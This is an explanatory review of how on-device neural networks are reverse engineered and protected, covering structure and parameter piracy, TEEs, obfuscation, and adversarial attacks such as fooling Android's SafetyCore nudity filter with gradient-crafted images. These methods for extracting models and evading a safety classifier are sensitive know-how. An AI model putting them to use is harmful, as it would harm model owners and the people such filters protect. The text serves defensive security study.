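# Protecting deployed neural networks from reverse engineering: attackers who own the device, and the theft of structure and of parameters

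## Models on other people's devices and the attacker who owns the device

On-device inference means running a trained neural network on the user's phone, laptop, watch or car, rather than on a server belonging to the company that trained it. Inference is computing an output from an input. Training, which sets the numbers inside the network and costs far more, has already happened elsewhere. A company that offers its network as a cloud service keeps the network on its own servers, and users send it data and receive answers. A *model owner* that ships the network to devices it does not control has to give every user a complete working copy, and some of those users may want to find out how the copy works or reuse it.

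Owners have good reasons to ship models to devices anyway. In *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, a review of 71 papers, Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026) cite faster answers, lighter network traffic, and regulations in healthcare and finance that limit what data may leave the device. A local model also works offline and costs the owner nothing per request, as Chen and Iyengar (2025) note of Google's small language models in *On-device GenAI in Chrome, Chromebook Plus, and Pixel Watch with LiteRT-LM*. Their examples, the Chrome browser, Chromebooks and Pixel Watches, reach hundreds of millions of devices. In spring 2026, Chrome began automatically downloading a file named weights.bin, and many users noticed. The models take up about 4 GB once installed, according to Kerns (2026) in *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants*.

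Most shipped models are smaller and less visible. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026) counted 320 model files on one virtual test device running iOS 26.1, including 32 for voice features, 27 for ranking search results, 22 for managing power and six for filtering text messages. *Breaking SafetyCore* (Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine, 2025) examines a classifier for sensitive images in SafetyCore, an Android system service. Cars run networks that detect pedestrians. Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models, so nobody needs to reverse engineer those. The difficulty arises when a model's owner wants to run it on a user's device and keep it secret from that user.

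### What the owner ships

A shipped model consists of a computation graph, the settings of each layer, and the learned numbers. The graph is a list of operations and the connections between them. The documentation for ONNX, an open format for moving models between tools, gives a small example with two nodes, MatMul and Add, which multiply an input by a matrix and add a constant to produce the output. Microsoft describes a full-sized .onnx file as having the same structure, with named inputs and outputs, operator nodes, and "initializers", the constant arrays that hold the learned weights. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a systematisation of attacks and defences for AI on phones, also lists what usually ships with the model, such as class labels, or a vocabulary and the tokenizer that cuts text into units.

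Model formats differ in how they store a network's structure and weights. The published schema for .tflite, the format of Google's LiteRT library, keeps the description of the graph separate from the buffers of raw weights. Agyemang and colleagues describe the three variants of Apple's Core ML format: a single self-contained file, a package that separates structure from weights, and a compiled bundle with an undocumented layout. The operating system runs the compiled bundle.

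An *inference engine* such as LiteRT reads the file, reserves memory, and sends each operation to the main processor, the graphics chip or a neural accelerator. The engine is generic and contains nothing specific to any one model. The file therefore has to hold everything needed to run the network, and a stranger with the same file and a free copy of the engine is as well placed as the app that came with it. (Encryption changes this, but only until the app decrypts the file for its own use.)

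Model owners can also use a deep learning compiler, which translates the network's graph into machine code for a particular processor. The result is an executable program with no separate model file, and the layers appear only as loops over arrays. This makes the model harder to read, but several tools, including *NeuroDeX* (2025), decompile such programs back into networks.

### A network with 197 parameters

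Take a toy network that sorts greyscale images of 6 by 6 pixels into two classes. Its first layer is convolutional. It slides two small grids of weights, called kernels, over the image; at each position it multiplies the weights by the pixels beneath them, sums the products and adds a constant, the bias. A 3-by-3 kernel fits into the image in 4 × 4 = 16 positions, so two kernels yield 32 numbers. The second layer is fully connected, meaning that each of its five units takes a weighted sum of all 32. The third layer does the same with those five and produces two scores, of which the larger wins. In symbols, with $x$ for the image:

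$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(K * x+b_1),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_2h_1+b_2),\qquad y=W_3h_2+b_3$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Without it the three layers would collapse into a single linear one.

| Layer | Settings | Weights | Biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, convolutional | 2 kernels of 3 × 3, step 1, no padding | 2 × 9 = 18 | 2 |
| 2, fully connected | 32 inputs, 5 outputs | 32 × 5 = 160 | 5 |
| 3, fully connected | 5 inputs, 2 outputs | 5 × 2 = 10 | 2 |
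| Total | | 188 | 9 |

The *structure* of this network, which many papers call its architecture, is everything in the first two columns plus the wiring and the two ReLUs. The *parameters* are the 188 weights and 9 biases, 197 numbers in all. The structure can be described in a few lines, and that description includes none of the parameters. Two companies could train the same structure on different images and end up with entirely different parameters.

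A network's structure and parameters are related, though. Adding a one-pixel border of zeros around the image makes each kernel yield 36 numbers instead of 16, so the second layer needs 360 weights rather than 160. Parameters also reveal structure, so someone who finds a 5-by-32 array of weights already knows most of what there is to know about the second layer.

### Quantisation, fine-tuning and trusted execution environments

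Training usually uses 32-bit parameters. *Quantisation* replaces them with shorter numbers, often 8-bit integers $q$ that share a scale $s$, so that each weight $w \approx s\,q$. With $s = 0.01$, a weight of 0.537 becomes the integer 54 and comes back as 0.54. The toy network shrinks from 788 bytes to roughly 200. Owners quantise networks to save memory and battery life and to run them faster. Quantisation hides very little from a thief, who gets the same slightly rounded weights that the owner shipped, so the stolen copy works just as well.

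*Fine-tuning* is further training of a trained network on a smaller set of new data. To make the toy network distinguish four classes, one would replace its last layer with a four-output layer, keep the other 185 parameters as starting values, and continue training. Those values already encode useful features of images, so fine-tuning tends to need less data than training from random values. Model owners use related methods. Chen and Iyengar describe several Chrome features that share one base model, each feature with its own small set of add-on weights (a LoRA adapter). An attacker can also fine-tune, starting from someone else's weights.

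A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a part of a processor whose code and memory are meant to be unreadable to the rest of the device, including the operating system. Arm's TrustZone and Intel's SGX are well-known examples. A model's owner can run the whole network inside a TEE, or protect only selected layers or weights and run the rest on the ordinary processor. How well a TEE protects them depends on who has the device. *Code Renewability for Native Software Protection* (2020) describes TrustZone as effective only on well-configured systems, warns that an attacker in a lab can easily disable it, and adds that many cheaper devices have no such hardware.

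### From licence checks to neural networks

Security research has mostly assumed that the attacker is an outsider. In a man-in-the-middle attack, for example, someone intercepts the connection between a customer and her bank, both of whom are honest. Falcarin, Collberg and colleagues (2011), in *Software Protection*, contrast this with the *man-at-the-end* attack, in which the attacker is the person operating the computer. That person may tamper with a program, reverse engineer it to extract its design, or clone it and distribute copies. They write that software protection began with licence checks in computer games, which were often weak. It later expanded to white-box cryptography, which uses a key inside a program that the attacker can read, and which film and music companies wanted for preventing piracy. By 2011 the concern had spread to smart electricity meters and military sensors.

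They wrote that a defender has to assume an "all-powerful adversary" with full access to the software and the hardware, and that under very general circumstances the problem has no solution. They refer to a 2001 result by Barak and colleagues on the impossibility of obfuscating programs. (*Obfuscation* changes a program so that it computes the same results but is harder to understand or reuse.) In *Toward Digital Asset Protection*, Collberg, Davidson and colleagues (2011) argued that an evaluation should state how long a defence lasts, since every defence eventually gives way to a determined attacker. They also complained that the field still relied on obscurity, against the old rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure when everything except the key is public. In *Design, Implementation, and Automation of a Risk Management Approach*, Basile, De Sutter and colleagues (2023) found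 that obscurity was still everywhere in the industry, and described the aim of protection as delaying the attack and lowering its expected return.

Collberg and colleagues wrote in 2011 that the subject is difficult partly because the attacker is human, with a human's creativity and motivation. That premise is now dated. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models two small programs that human reverse engineers had analysed in an earlier study, and scored each model on seven points of understanding per program. For three models (GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3), the tests ruled out a shortfall of more than one point against the top human group on both programs, and the models were much faster. Neither program was a neural network, and large programs can still exceed what such a model can take in at once. Even so, a defence that works by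 using up an expert's time is less effective when a model can do the expert's work quickly.

In *DeepObfuscation*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2018) extended Collberg and colleagues' man-at-the-end model to neural networks. In their scenario, a company releases an app containing a network of novel design, trained on valuable data, and a competitor has full access to a phone or computer running the app. The competitor may copy the design (*structure piracy*) or reuse the trained parameters (*parameter piracy*), but is assumed to lack the original training data. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) assumes a slightly stronger attacker, who queries the deployed model to obtain labelled data amounting to less than 1% of the training set.

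Xu and colleagues also noted a difference from ordinary software. An attacker must understand a conventional program before changing it, but can fine-tune a network's weights on new data without understanding them. Weights come out of an automatic process, and hardly anyone understands them, including the owner. Making them unintelligible therefore achieves little by itself, and a protection has to make them hard to reuse.

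### What full access allows

A man-at-the-end attacker, then, has full access to the device on which the software runs, and is often its lawful user. Concretely, this attacker can:

- read everything in storage, including what an app downloaded after installation. For many of Apple's built-in models Agyemang and colleagues did not even need a phone, because Apple distributes its firmware images publicly;
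- attach a debugger, a tool that pauses a running program and displays its internal state. *Resilient Self-Debugging Software Protection* (2020) lists recording traces, dumping cryptographic keys and running fragments of code out of context. The major operating systems allow only one debugger per program, so some protected programs debug themselves to keep the seat occupied, and attackers then have to defeat the self-debugger first;
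- dump the memory, where an encrypted model has to appear in decrypted form before an ordinary engine can compute with it;
- alter the program, the model or the operating system. Agyemang and colleagues changed 16 bytes in one weight file of an Apple model that predicts user interactions, and its answer flipped on seven of eight test inputs. The system verifies its sealed volume at boot, and they observed no further check when a program used the file;
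- measure the hardware. The attacker's bench in De Sutter (2016), in *Advanced Software Protection*, holds an oscilloscope, developer boards, a debugger that connects to the chip itself, and a screwdriver. Power consumption during inference can betray a network's structure to someone who never sees the file;
- run the model without limit, on any input, offline, in an emulator with the operating system's defences switched off.

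An attacker who can read the model's file or memory has *white-box access* and can see the structure and the parameters. With *black-box access*, the attacker can only run the model, as often as they like, choosing inputs and seeing outputs but nothing in between. Confidentiality protections for shipped models try to move the attacker from white-box towards black-box access. They can hardly go further, because the lawful user must be able to run the model and may be the attacker. Black-box access is still useful, since the attacker can use the recorded outputs to train a *surrogate model*, their own network built to behave like the original.

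### Attackers with less, and attacks on someone else's phone

An attacker on the network starts from a much weaker position than one who owns the device, perhaps with only unprivileged access through a web server, and has to break in. The machine's owner also helps the defender by installing updates and guarding the passwords. A man-at-the-end attacker is the owner, so the defender has no such help. Basile and colleagues point out that a protection then cannot rely on other services on the device, because the attacker controls those too. It can use only what is inside the protected program, or a remote server.

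Someone who queries a cloud AI service has only black-box access, and the provider can see every query, charge for it, cap the number, close the account, or replace the model overnight. Researchers have still copied models through such interfaces. By contrast, someone who holds a shipped model can query it as often as they like, and if it runs offline, the model's owner has no log to check afterwards.

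Papers on attacks against on-device models do not always specify whose device is attacked, even though the seriousness of a result depends on it. Huang and colleagues distinguish attackers who control a model's inputs, those who can access the model file, and those who observe the model as it runs. They judge that file access is often the more practical assumption, because the file ships to every user and attackers can work on their own installation. Observing execution is practical on the attacker's own instrumented device, but it is a much stronger assumption when the target is another user's live device.

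The 16-byte edit to Apple's model, for example, requires an attacker who has administrator rights and has also broken the boot protections. Agyemang and colleagues distinguish this attacker from an ordinary app, an attacker with only administrator rights, and a remote party who can only send a message or a picture, none of whom can make the edit. They made it on their own jailbroken virtual device. To make it on a victim's phone, an attacker would first have to take over that phone just as thoroughly. Someone stealing a model doesn't need access to anyone else's phone, because they can buy their own and install the app on it.

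An attacker who studies a model on their own device can also attack other people's devices, because the copies are identical. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* that app stores distribute the same model to every user, so anyone who opens one copy has white-box knowledge of the rest. The attacker can then craft inputs that fool the model on a stranger's phone. In a preliminary test on a simple network, existing defences against such inputs gave some protection when the attacker knew nothing of the target's internals. Once the attacker had studied an identical copy, all of them failed except retraining the network with different settings, which takes a lot of resources to do for every user. Copies can also be identical across product lines. All 22 single-file models that Agyemang and colleagues found in Apple's iPadOS 26.0.1 matched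 their iPhone counterparts byte for byte.

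## How structure piracy differs from parameter piracy

Xu and colleagues define the two piracies by what an attacker does after reverse engineering an app. In *structure piracy*, the attacker extracts the model's structure and uses it to design their own network. In *parameter piracy*, the attacker uses the well-tuned parameters to create new models, typically by training them further on other data. Structure piracy helps a competitor who lacks the expertise to design a good network, while parameter piracy helps one who lacks the large set of labelled data needed to train it.

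With the toy network, a structure pirate copies a short description of the layers (two 3-by-3 kernels, then five fully connected units, then two), sets the 197 parameters to random values and starts training. A parameter pirate copies the 197 trained values, or only the 185 outside the last layer if the new task has different classes.

For image networks, Xu and colleagues locate the valuable part of the structure in the *feature extractor*, the convolutional layers that turn an image into features. In all three networks they studied, the classifier after it was a single fully connected layer, so it had little structure worth copying. The networks differed in the blocks that their feature extractors repeat. GoogLeNet's block runs four sequences of convolutions side by side and joins their outputs. ResNet's adds the outputs of two branches. DenseNet's passes the outputs of earlier layers to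 later ones.

### Either theft can happen without the other

In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) recovered the structure of neural networks but not their weights. They held an electromagnetic probe over Google's Edge TPU, a chip that runs neural networks on small devices, and worked out each layer's type, size and settings from the chip's emissions during inference. They report 99.91% accuracy in recovering these settings. Their targets included image networks such as MobileNet V3 and ResNet-50. A competitor who did the same could copy the network's design but would have to train it from random weights.

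Parameter piracy can likewise happen without stealing the structure. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* considers an owner who fine-tunes a public language model on private data. The attacker identifies the public model and downloads it to get the whole structure. Only the fine-tuned weights are still secret, and the paper's attack, Collapse, targets them.

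Structure piracy mostly doesn't depend on stealing the parameters, because the thief can train new weights. A parameter pirate always needs the structure too, since stolen weights are useless until the thief knows which layer each array belongs to and what that layer does with it. An unprotected model file supplies both. The distinction matters once the owner adds a protection, because it can block one kind of piracy and leave the other open.

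### What each pirate needs and gains

| | Structure piracy | Parameter piracy |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker takes | Layer types, sizes, settings and connections | Trained weights and biases |
| What the attacker must still supply | A full training set, the compute for a full training run, skill in training | The structure, a small data set for the new task, a short training run |
| How to measure success | Differences between the recovered design and the true one | Error in the weights, or how well the copy performs |
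| What partial recovery is worth | Fewer designs left to try | Less training data needed |
| Which protection answers it | Shipping a different structure that gives nearly the same results | Masking the weights, or keeping them inside a TEE |

A structure pirate also needs the training recipe. In *Model Reverse Engineering Threats for Neural Network Hardware*, Potluri and Koushanfar treat this recipe (the batch size, the optimisation algorithm, and the settings that keep a network from memorising its training data) as a separate thing to steal. Inference uses none of these, so a shipped model need not contain them. However, a structure pirate is less tied to the owner's task than a parameter pirate is. Hong, Davinroy and colleagues (2020), in *How to 0wn NAS in Your Spare Time*, argue that a novel design usually suits several tasks and keeps its advantage when the thief trains it on different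 data.

Hong and colleagues score a stolen structure by counting the edits needed to turn the recovered graph into the true one (the *graph edit distance*) and by adding up the errors in the layer settings. If a thief reconstructed the toy network with six units in its second layer instead of five, the graph edit distance would be zero and the settings error would be one. Neither number shows whether the design was worth stealing, which the thief can learn only by training it and comparing it with the best public design trained on the same data.

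For weights, the obvious measure is the largest error in any one of them, $\max|\theta-\hat\theta|$, where $\theta$ stands for the true parameters and $\hat\theta$ for the recovered ones. This can mislead. Swap two of the toy network's five hidden units, along with all their connections, and the network gives the same answer for every image, although many entries in its weight arrays have changed. It is often better to compare behaviour. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, distinguish *accuracy*, where the copy performs as well as the original on some kind of data, from *fidelity*, where it gives nearly the same output on every valid input. Accuracy is enough for most thieves. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* accordingly counts an attack as successful when

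$$\mathrm{Acc}(\text{surrogate}) \ge \mathrm{Acc}(\text{original}) - \delta$$

for some small tolerance $\delta$, however far the surrogate's weights are from the original's.

Both structure and parameters keep some value when a thief gets only part of them. Hong and colleagues reconstructed two designs by watching which library functions a program called. The sequence of calls alone left 20 possible graphs for MalConv, a malware detector, and 180,224 for ProxylessNAS-CPU, an image network. They then used timing information to eliminate all but one in each case. A thief without the timing information could still have tried some of the candidates, because training adapts the weights to whatever structure it is given. A wrong guess about the width of a layer would probably reduce accuracy or speed a little.

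The leading bits of a weight matter most to an attacker because they narrow the range in which it can lie. In the toy network, the weight stored as 54 is 00110110 in binary, so the first two digits alone place it between 0 and 63, or between 0 and 0.63 after scaling. Potluri and Koushanfar describe an experiment in which Hector and colleagues used a laser to recover the leading bits of a network's weights on a microcontroller. With the resulting ranges and as little as 8% of the training data, Hector and colleagues trained a substitute that was nearly as accurate as the original. Xu and colleagues' attacker has none of the original data, however, and would have to find other data to use instead.

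Protections against the two kinds of piracy overlap only partly. Masked weights usually keep the dimensions of the original arrays because the ordinary processor has to multiply them, so the layer sizes stay visible. Xu and colleagues replace the structure with a shallow imitation of the original, which also replaces the weights, so they hoped it would hinder both kinds of piracy. A TEE that holds the entire network protects against both as long as the TEE is not breached.

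### Two demonstrations from 2018

Xu and colleagues demonstrated parameter piracy by reusing the trained weights of two networks on other data, as a thief would. They had trained both networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, with 5,000 training images per class.

In the *incremental learning* experiment, which extends the number of classes, they gave a modified GoogLeNet a new last layer with 100 outputs and trained it on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and only 500 training images for each. In the *transfer learning* experiment, which adapts a network to a different kind of data, they moved a ResNet to STL10, which has ten classes with 500 labelled training images each. They also tried a variant on STL10 that needed less computation, freezing the feature extractor and training only the last layer.

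| Starting point | CIFAR-100, GoogLeNet | STL10, ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Random values | 58.49% | 58.67% |
| Reused weights, feature extractor frozen | – | 72.91% |
| Reused weights, all layers fine-tuned | 67.95% | 77.94% |

Reusing the weights raised accuracy by about 9 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and 19 on STL10. On STL10, freezing the feature extractor still gave three quarters of the gain, so a thief could get most of the benefit by training only one layer.

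The from-scratch runs can be read as structure piracy. They used the same designs, so they show roughly how well a thief would do with the copied structure and the same small data set but no weights. The gap between the rows is what the weights add for a thief who already has the structure. The experiments can't show how much the structure itself was worth, because that would require another run with an inferior design.

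The experiments are also small, and Xu and colleagues give one figure for each run with no error bars. Later in the same paper, the fine-tuned GoogLeNet scores 66.5% on CIFAR-100 and the ResNet 78.86% on STL10, so results vary by about a point between tables. That variation is too small to explain gaps of 9 and 19 points. But the tasks favoured the parameter thief. STL10's classes are almost the same as CIFAR-10's, so the ResNet had already trained on 50,000 pictures of similar things. On CIFAR-100, both runs used identical training settings, and settings that suit fine-tuning may not suit a network that starts from random values.

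A bigger problem is that neither experiment measured what the stolen weights add beyond the best free ones. Someone who can't afford to train from scratch can now download a public network, weights included, and fine-tune it instead of stealing one, so stolen weights are worth only their advantage over the free ones.

### Why fine-tuning needs no understanding

An attacker who wants an ordinary program to skip its licence check has to find the check among many thousands of instructions, work out what it does, and alter it without breaking anything else. Guessing is hopeless because changing one bit of an instruction may turn it into a different instruction or crash the program, and the attacker has no formula for finding which bit would bring the program closer to the desired behaviour.

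For a neural network there is such a formula. The attacker collects inputs with the answers they want, and defines a loss $L$ that measures how far the network's outputs are from those answers. Because the network consists of multiplications, additions and simple functions such as ReLU, calculus gives the effect of each weight $w$ on the loss. Training then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces it:

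$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

To adjust the weight that the toy network stores as 54, an attacker would first convert it back to 0.54. Suppose the weight multiplies an input of 2, which gives an output of 1.08, and the attacker wants 1.5. With half the squared error as the loss, the derivative with respect to the weight is (1.08 − 1.5) × 2 = −0.84. A step with $\eta = 0.1$ raises the weight to 0.624 and the output to about 1.25. The attacker doesn't need to know what the weight meant or what the network used it for. Free software does this for millions of weights at once and repeats it until the answers are good enough.

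The contrast with ordinary code applies only when the thief wants to change something, since copying a program whole takes no understanding either. Fine-tuning takes some skill too, since freezing the wrong layers would have lowered a thief's score on STL10 by 5 points. It also requires examples, because an attacker who can't produce inputs that illustrate the new behaviour has nothing to compute a loss from.

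### Five criteria for a protection

A protection against model piracy therefore has to do more than confuse a reader. Xu and colleagues propose to judge one by five criteria:

| Criterion | What it measures | Which piracy it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Extra model size and inference time | Neither directly; a costly protection goes unused |
| Information leakage | How much the protected model reveals of the original structure | Structure piracy |
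| Fine-tuning ability | How much worse the protected model learns a new task than the original does | Parameter piracy |
| Resilience | How well the protection withstands attempts to undo it | Both |
| Scalability | Whether the method works on other kinds of model | Neither directly |

Information leakage and fine-tuning ability apply to an attacker who uses the protected model without first trying to undo its protection. Resilience applies to an attacker who first tries to recover the original structure or restore the model's ability to learn. Xu and colleagues regard resilience as the measure of security and the other two as measures of effectiveness.

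Only some of these have numerical measures. To measure fine-tuning ability, Xu and colleagues train the original and the protected model on the same new task and compute the relative decline, $1 - a_{\text{protected}}/a_{\text{original}}$, where $a$ is accuracy. A fall from 80% to 76% is therefore a decline of 5%. They give no measure of information leakage, although the graph edit distance of Hong and colleagues could serve as one.

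A decline in fine-tuning ability is hard to interpret without knowing how well the thief could do without the stolen weights. To make the weights worthless in the 2018 demonstrations, a protection would have had to lower the thief's results to those of training from scratch, a decline of about 14% on CIFAR-100 and 25% on STL10. After any smaller decline, the thief is still better off for having stolen them. The criteria also don't cover the simplest kind of theft, which is copying the whole model and using it for its original purpose. A protected model must stay accurate for its lawful users, so this thief loses nothing, however poorly the model fine-tunes.

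*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* sets three requirements for any method of masking weights. The results must stay correct, the extra work inside the TEE must be small, and an attacker with a limited number of observations and labelled examples must fail to build an accurate surrogate. None of these concerns leakage of the structure, which is already public in this setting.

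### What a structure is worth now

Many app developers had stopped designing their own networks by 2021. Huang, Hu and Chen (2021), in *Robustness of on-device Models*, searched 62,822 Android apps in image-related categories and found 267 models in Google's .tflite format. They scored structures and parameters separately. The structural score for two models is

$$\frac{2\,L_{\text{match}}}{L_{\text{total}}}$$

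where $L_{\text{match}}$ is the number of identical layers that occur in the same order in both models, and $L_{\text{total}}$ is the number of layers in the two models together. Networks of 30 and 32 layers that share 28 would score 56/62, or 0.90.

Of the 267 models, 182 were identical copies from a Google vision framework. Of the other 85, 43 (50.59%) scored above 0.8 against a public model in TensorFlow Hub, Google's repository of pretrained networks, though the paper's introduction and conclusion give 61.18%. Only six of those 43 were more than 95% similar in their parameters. Most of these developers seem to have taken the structure from a public model and changed at least some of the weights. The sample is old and small, but *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025) still describes fine-tuning a public model as common practice, because training a new one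 is expensive.

Language models on phones follow the same pattern, sometimes openly. In *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview*, Chou and Chang (2026) call Google's open Gemma 4 models "the foundation for the next generation of Gemini Nano", the language model that Google ships with Android. Google adds its own optimisations, so the shipped model may differ in places, but anyone can start learning about the shipped model's general design by downloading Gemma 4.

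Recent security papers have adjusted to this. *TZ-LLM* (2025) defines its attacker as someone who tries to steal a language model's parameters, or intermediate results that would help to steal them. *SecureInfer* (2025) lists weights, fine-tuned parameters, adapters and intermediate values among the things to protect, but not the structure. *Invisible Hands* (2025) assumes that the attacker knows the structure, because companies describe it in model cards and announcements but keep the weights secret.

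The secret can be as small as a model's LoRA adapters. *AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a common defence that puts only these adapters inside the TEE, because they are the parts that the owner trained on private data. The rest of the model may be free to download. An adapter leaves the original array of weights unchanged and adds the product of two thin arrays to it. A 2,048 by 2,048 array holds about 4.2 million weights, while a rank-8 adapter for it has 2 × 2,048 × 8 = 32,768, less than 1% as many.

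In Potluri and Koushanfar's survey of attacks and defences for neural network hardware, 81% of the attack papers concern the structure and 19% the parameters. This probably reflects the difficulty of stealing parameters more than their value. When a chip does thousands of multiplications at once, its power use or radiation reveals little about any single weight. Potluri and Koushanfar give this as the reason why most attacks through such physical signals either recover only the structure or target simpler chips.

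Owners still have reason to hide some structures, such as those found through long computer searches. In *neural architecture search*, a program tries out many designs and keeps the best. Hong and colleagues estimated that finding one well-known family, NASNet, took almost 40,000 hours of GPU time, and they reconstructed ProxylessNAS-CPU without error in 12 hours on ordinary processors. This comparison somewhat overstates the saving. The search for ProxylessNAS itself reportedly took 200 GPU hours, and the 40,000 hours went into finding a starting design, which a competitor could have taken from the published literature. The attackers also knew which building blocks the search had used. Even so, 12 hours is much less than 200, and a company that had run the whole search in private would have lost the advantage of all that work.

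Layer sizes can be secret too, even when everyone knows the general design. OpenAI and Google withheld the size and architecture of GPT-4 and PaLM 2. Carlini and colleagues showed that one such number, the width $h$ of the network's last hidden layer, leaks through the outputs. A language model computes a score for each of the $l$ entries in its vocabulary by multiplying the $h$ hidden values by an $l \times h$ array $W$. Since $h$ is much smaller than $l$, every list of scores is a combination of the same $h$ columns. Collect more than $h$ such lists in a matrix $Q$, and

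$$\mathrm{rank}(Q) = h$$

where the rank is the number of lists that are independent of one another. On Pythia-1.4B, a public model, that number stopped growing at 2,048, the true width. For OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, the measurement cost under $200.

OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make this harder. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) has since extended the idea one layer further down, where the outputs can also betray a narrow layer beneath the last one. These attacks target models in the cloud. Someone who can read a model file on their own device sees the width at once, as the length of an array. (The toy network would be safe from the attack on its outputs, since its two scores can't reveal five hidden units.)

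Devices with little memory and slow storage give model owners another reason to invest in structure. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which deep, narrow language models outperformed shallow, wide ones below a billion parameters. In 2026, Apple built a 20-billion-parameter model for its most capable devices that keeps all its weights in flash storage and uses 1 to 4 billion of them at a time. Comparable designs swap weights at every word, but flash is too slow for that, so the model chooses a set for each prompt and revises it only occasionally. Apple's announcement explains this idea but doesn't give the number or sizes of the layers. A competitor would need the model file or many experiments to learn the rest.

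Apple has at times published more about the structure of its models. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) reports that the last 37.5% of the layers in the company's earlier on-device model reuse stored values from the layers before them, which shortened the wait for the first word by about the same percentage. Because Apple published this detail, it is no longer a secret that a pirate could steal.

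A model's parameters can still be worth stealing after its structure is public. Microsoft's public blog post *Introducing Mu language model and how it enabled the agent* (2025) describes a language model of 330 million parameters that finds the right Windows setting from a plain-language request. Microsoft chose the layer sizes to fit the neural accelerators in its laptops, and split the network into a part that reads the request once and a part that writes the answer. On one Qualcomm chip, this design produced its first word with 47% less delay than a conventional model of similar size and ran 4.7 times as fast afterwards. The post even gives a configuration with 32 layers for reading and 12 for writing. But without fine-tuning, the model's precision on the Settings task was about half what Microsoft needed, and closing the gap took 3.6 million training samples. A rival could copy the design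 from the post, but to get the benefit of those samples it would have to produce similar ones or take the weights.

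## What a copied model costs its owner, and what recourse there is

When someone steals a copy of a model, the owner loses an advantage over others but still has the model and a working app. The size of the loss therefore depends on who took the copy and what they would have done without it.

A competitor who copies a model instead of training a similar one saves the cost of collecting and labelling data, the final training run, and all the failed runs before it. The owner would have spent this money anyway, but is harmed later if the competitor, with no development costs to recover, can sell the same feature for less. A thief in an unrelated market may do the owner no harm.

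Lost licence income matters mainly to companies that sell models to other developers or that charge users for a feature that runs on the device. Counting every copy as a lost sale overstates the loss. If 100 firms copy a model that costs $20,000 to license, and five of them would have paid, the owner has lost $100,000, not $2 million.

The remaining loss often falls on users. Someone who can read a model can find inputs that fool it, which makes a model meant to protect people less effective.

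### SafetyCore

In 2025 Guyomard and two colleagues demonstrated this on SafetyCore, a service Google had added to Android in November 2024. It classifies images for other apps, though only Google Messages used it at the time. When the classifier detects nudity in a picture, Messages blurs the picture and shows a warning. This happens on the phone, so Google never receives the picture. All three researchers worked for Skyld AI, a French company that sells protection for on-device models, so they had a commercial interest in showing that such models are at risk.

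They found the model unencrypted among the files the service had downloaded, and converted it to a format that can compute gradients. They turned the shipped 8-bit integer weights back into decimals and saw no significant difference in the model's behaviour.

Next they had to work out what the outputs meant. The model takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours and returns four scores between 0 and 1. Explicit pictures, but not harmless ones, pushed some of the scores above 0.5. The researchers inferred from this and the type of the last layer that the model checks for several kinds of content independently, and guessed which loss function Google had used to train it.

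Training uses the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight, while the image stays fixed. An attacker can instead keep the weights fixed and take the derivative with respect to each pixel value. This derivative shows whether making the pixel slightly brighter would raise or lower the loss. Using these derivatives to change many pixels can produce an *adversarial example*, an input altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model gets it wrong.

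Small changes suffice because there are so many of them. Suppose that a score were simply a weighted sum of the image's 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, each between 0 and 1, and that every weight were either 0.001 or −0.001. If an attacker changes each number by at most $\epsilon = 0.01$, always in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by

$$\epsilon\sum_i |w_i| = 0.01 \times 150{,}528 \times 0.001 \approx 1.5$$

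Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.004. Unlike those of a weighted sum, a real network's derivatives shift as the image changes, so attackers take many small steps and recompute the derivatives after each. Guyomard and colleagues used projected gradient descent, a standard method of this kind that also keeps the total change to each pixel within a set limit.

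Someone without the weights could estimate the derivatives by changing one input value at a time and rerunning the model, which would take more than 150,000 runs for a single step. Better black-box methods need far fewer runs, but someone with the weights can compute all the derivatives in one backward pass.

Researchers altered three harmless pictures and sent them to an Android phone, where Google Messages blurred all three. They wrote that the same method would get an explicit picture past the filter, but did not show this for ethical reasons. There is little reason to doubt them, since the attacker only has to reverse the goal of the computation. But three pictures are too few to establish a success rate, or to support their claim that an attacker can get any picture past the filter. JPEG compression would also remove part of the alteration, and an altered picture may no longer fool the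 filter after Google updates the model.

In their survey of attacks on phone models, Huang and colleagues describe an earlier attack that fooled 38 of 53 Android apps whose developers had adapted public models. But they consider such attacks hard to carry out in practice, because the attacker has to get the altered input to the victim's model, and users normally choose their own inputs. Someone checking a mole, for example, photographs their own arm. A filter for incoming messages is an exception because it judges pictures that other people send.

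### Cross-node attacks

A picture that fools SafetyCore on one phone should also fool it on every other phone with the same version. Zhang and colleagues call using one copy to attack the others a *cross-node attack*. They proposed a defence, VeilNN, which gives each user a slightly different version of the model. *Mind Your Boundaries* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), from an overlapping team, proposed another defence, BMO.

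VeilNN changes both the weights and the structure of each copy. Small random changes to the weights shift the boundaries between classes, so a picture just over the boundary in one copy may not be over it in another. VeilNN also splits, merges and inserts layers without changing the network's answers. These structural changes are meant to prevent an attacker from collecting many users' copies, lining up the weights and averaging out the random changes. They can't stop an adversarial example by themselves, because the network still makes the same mistakes.

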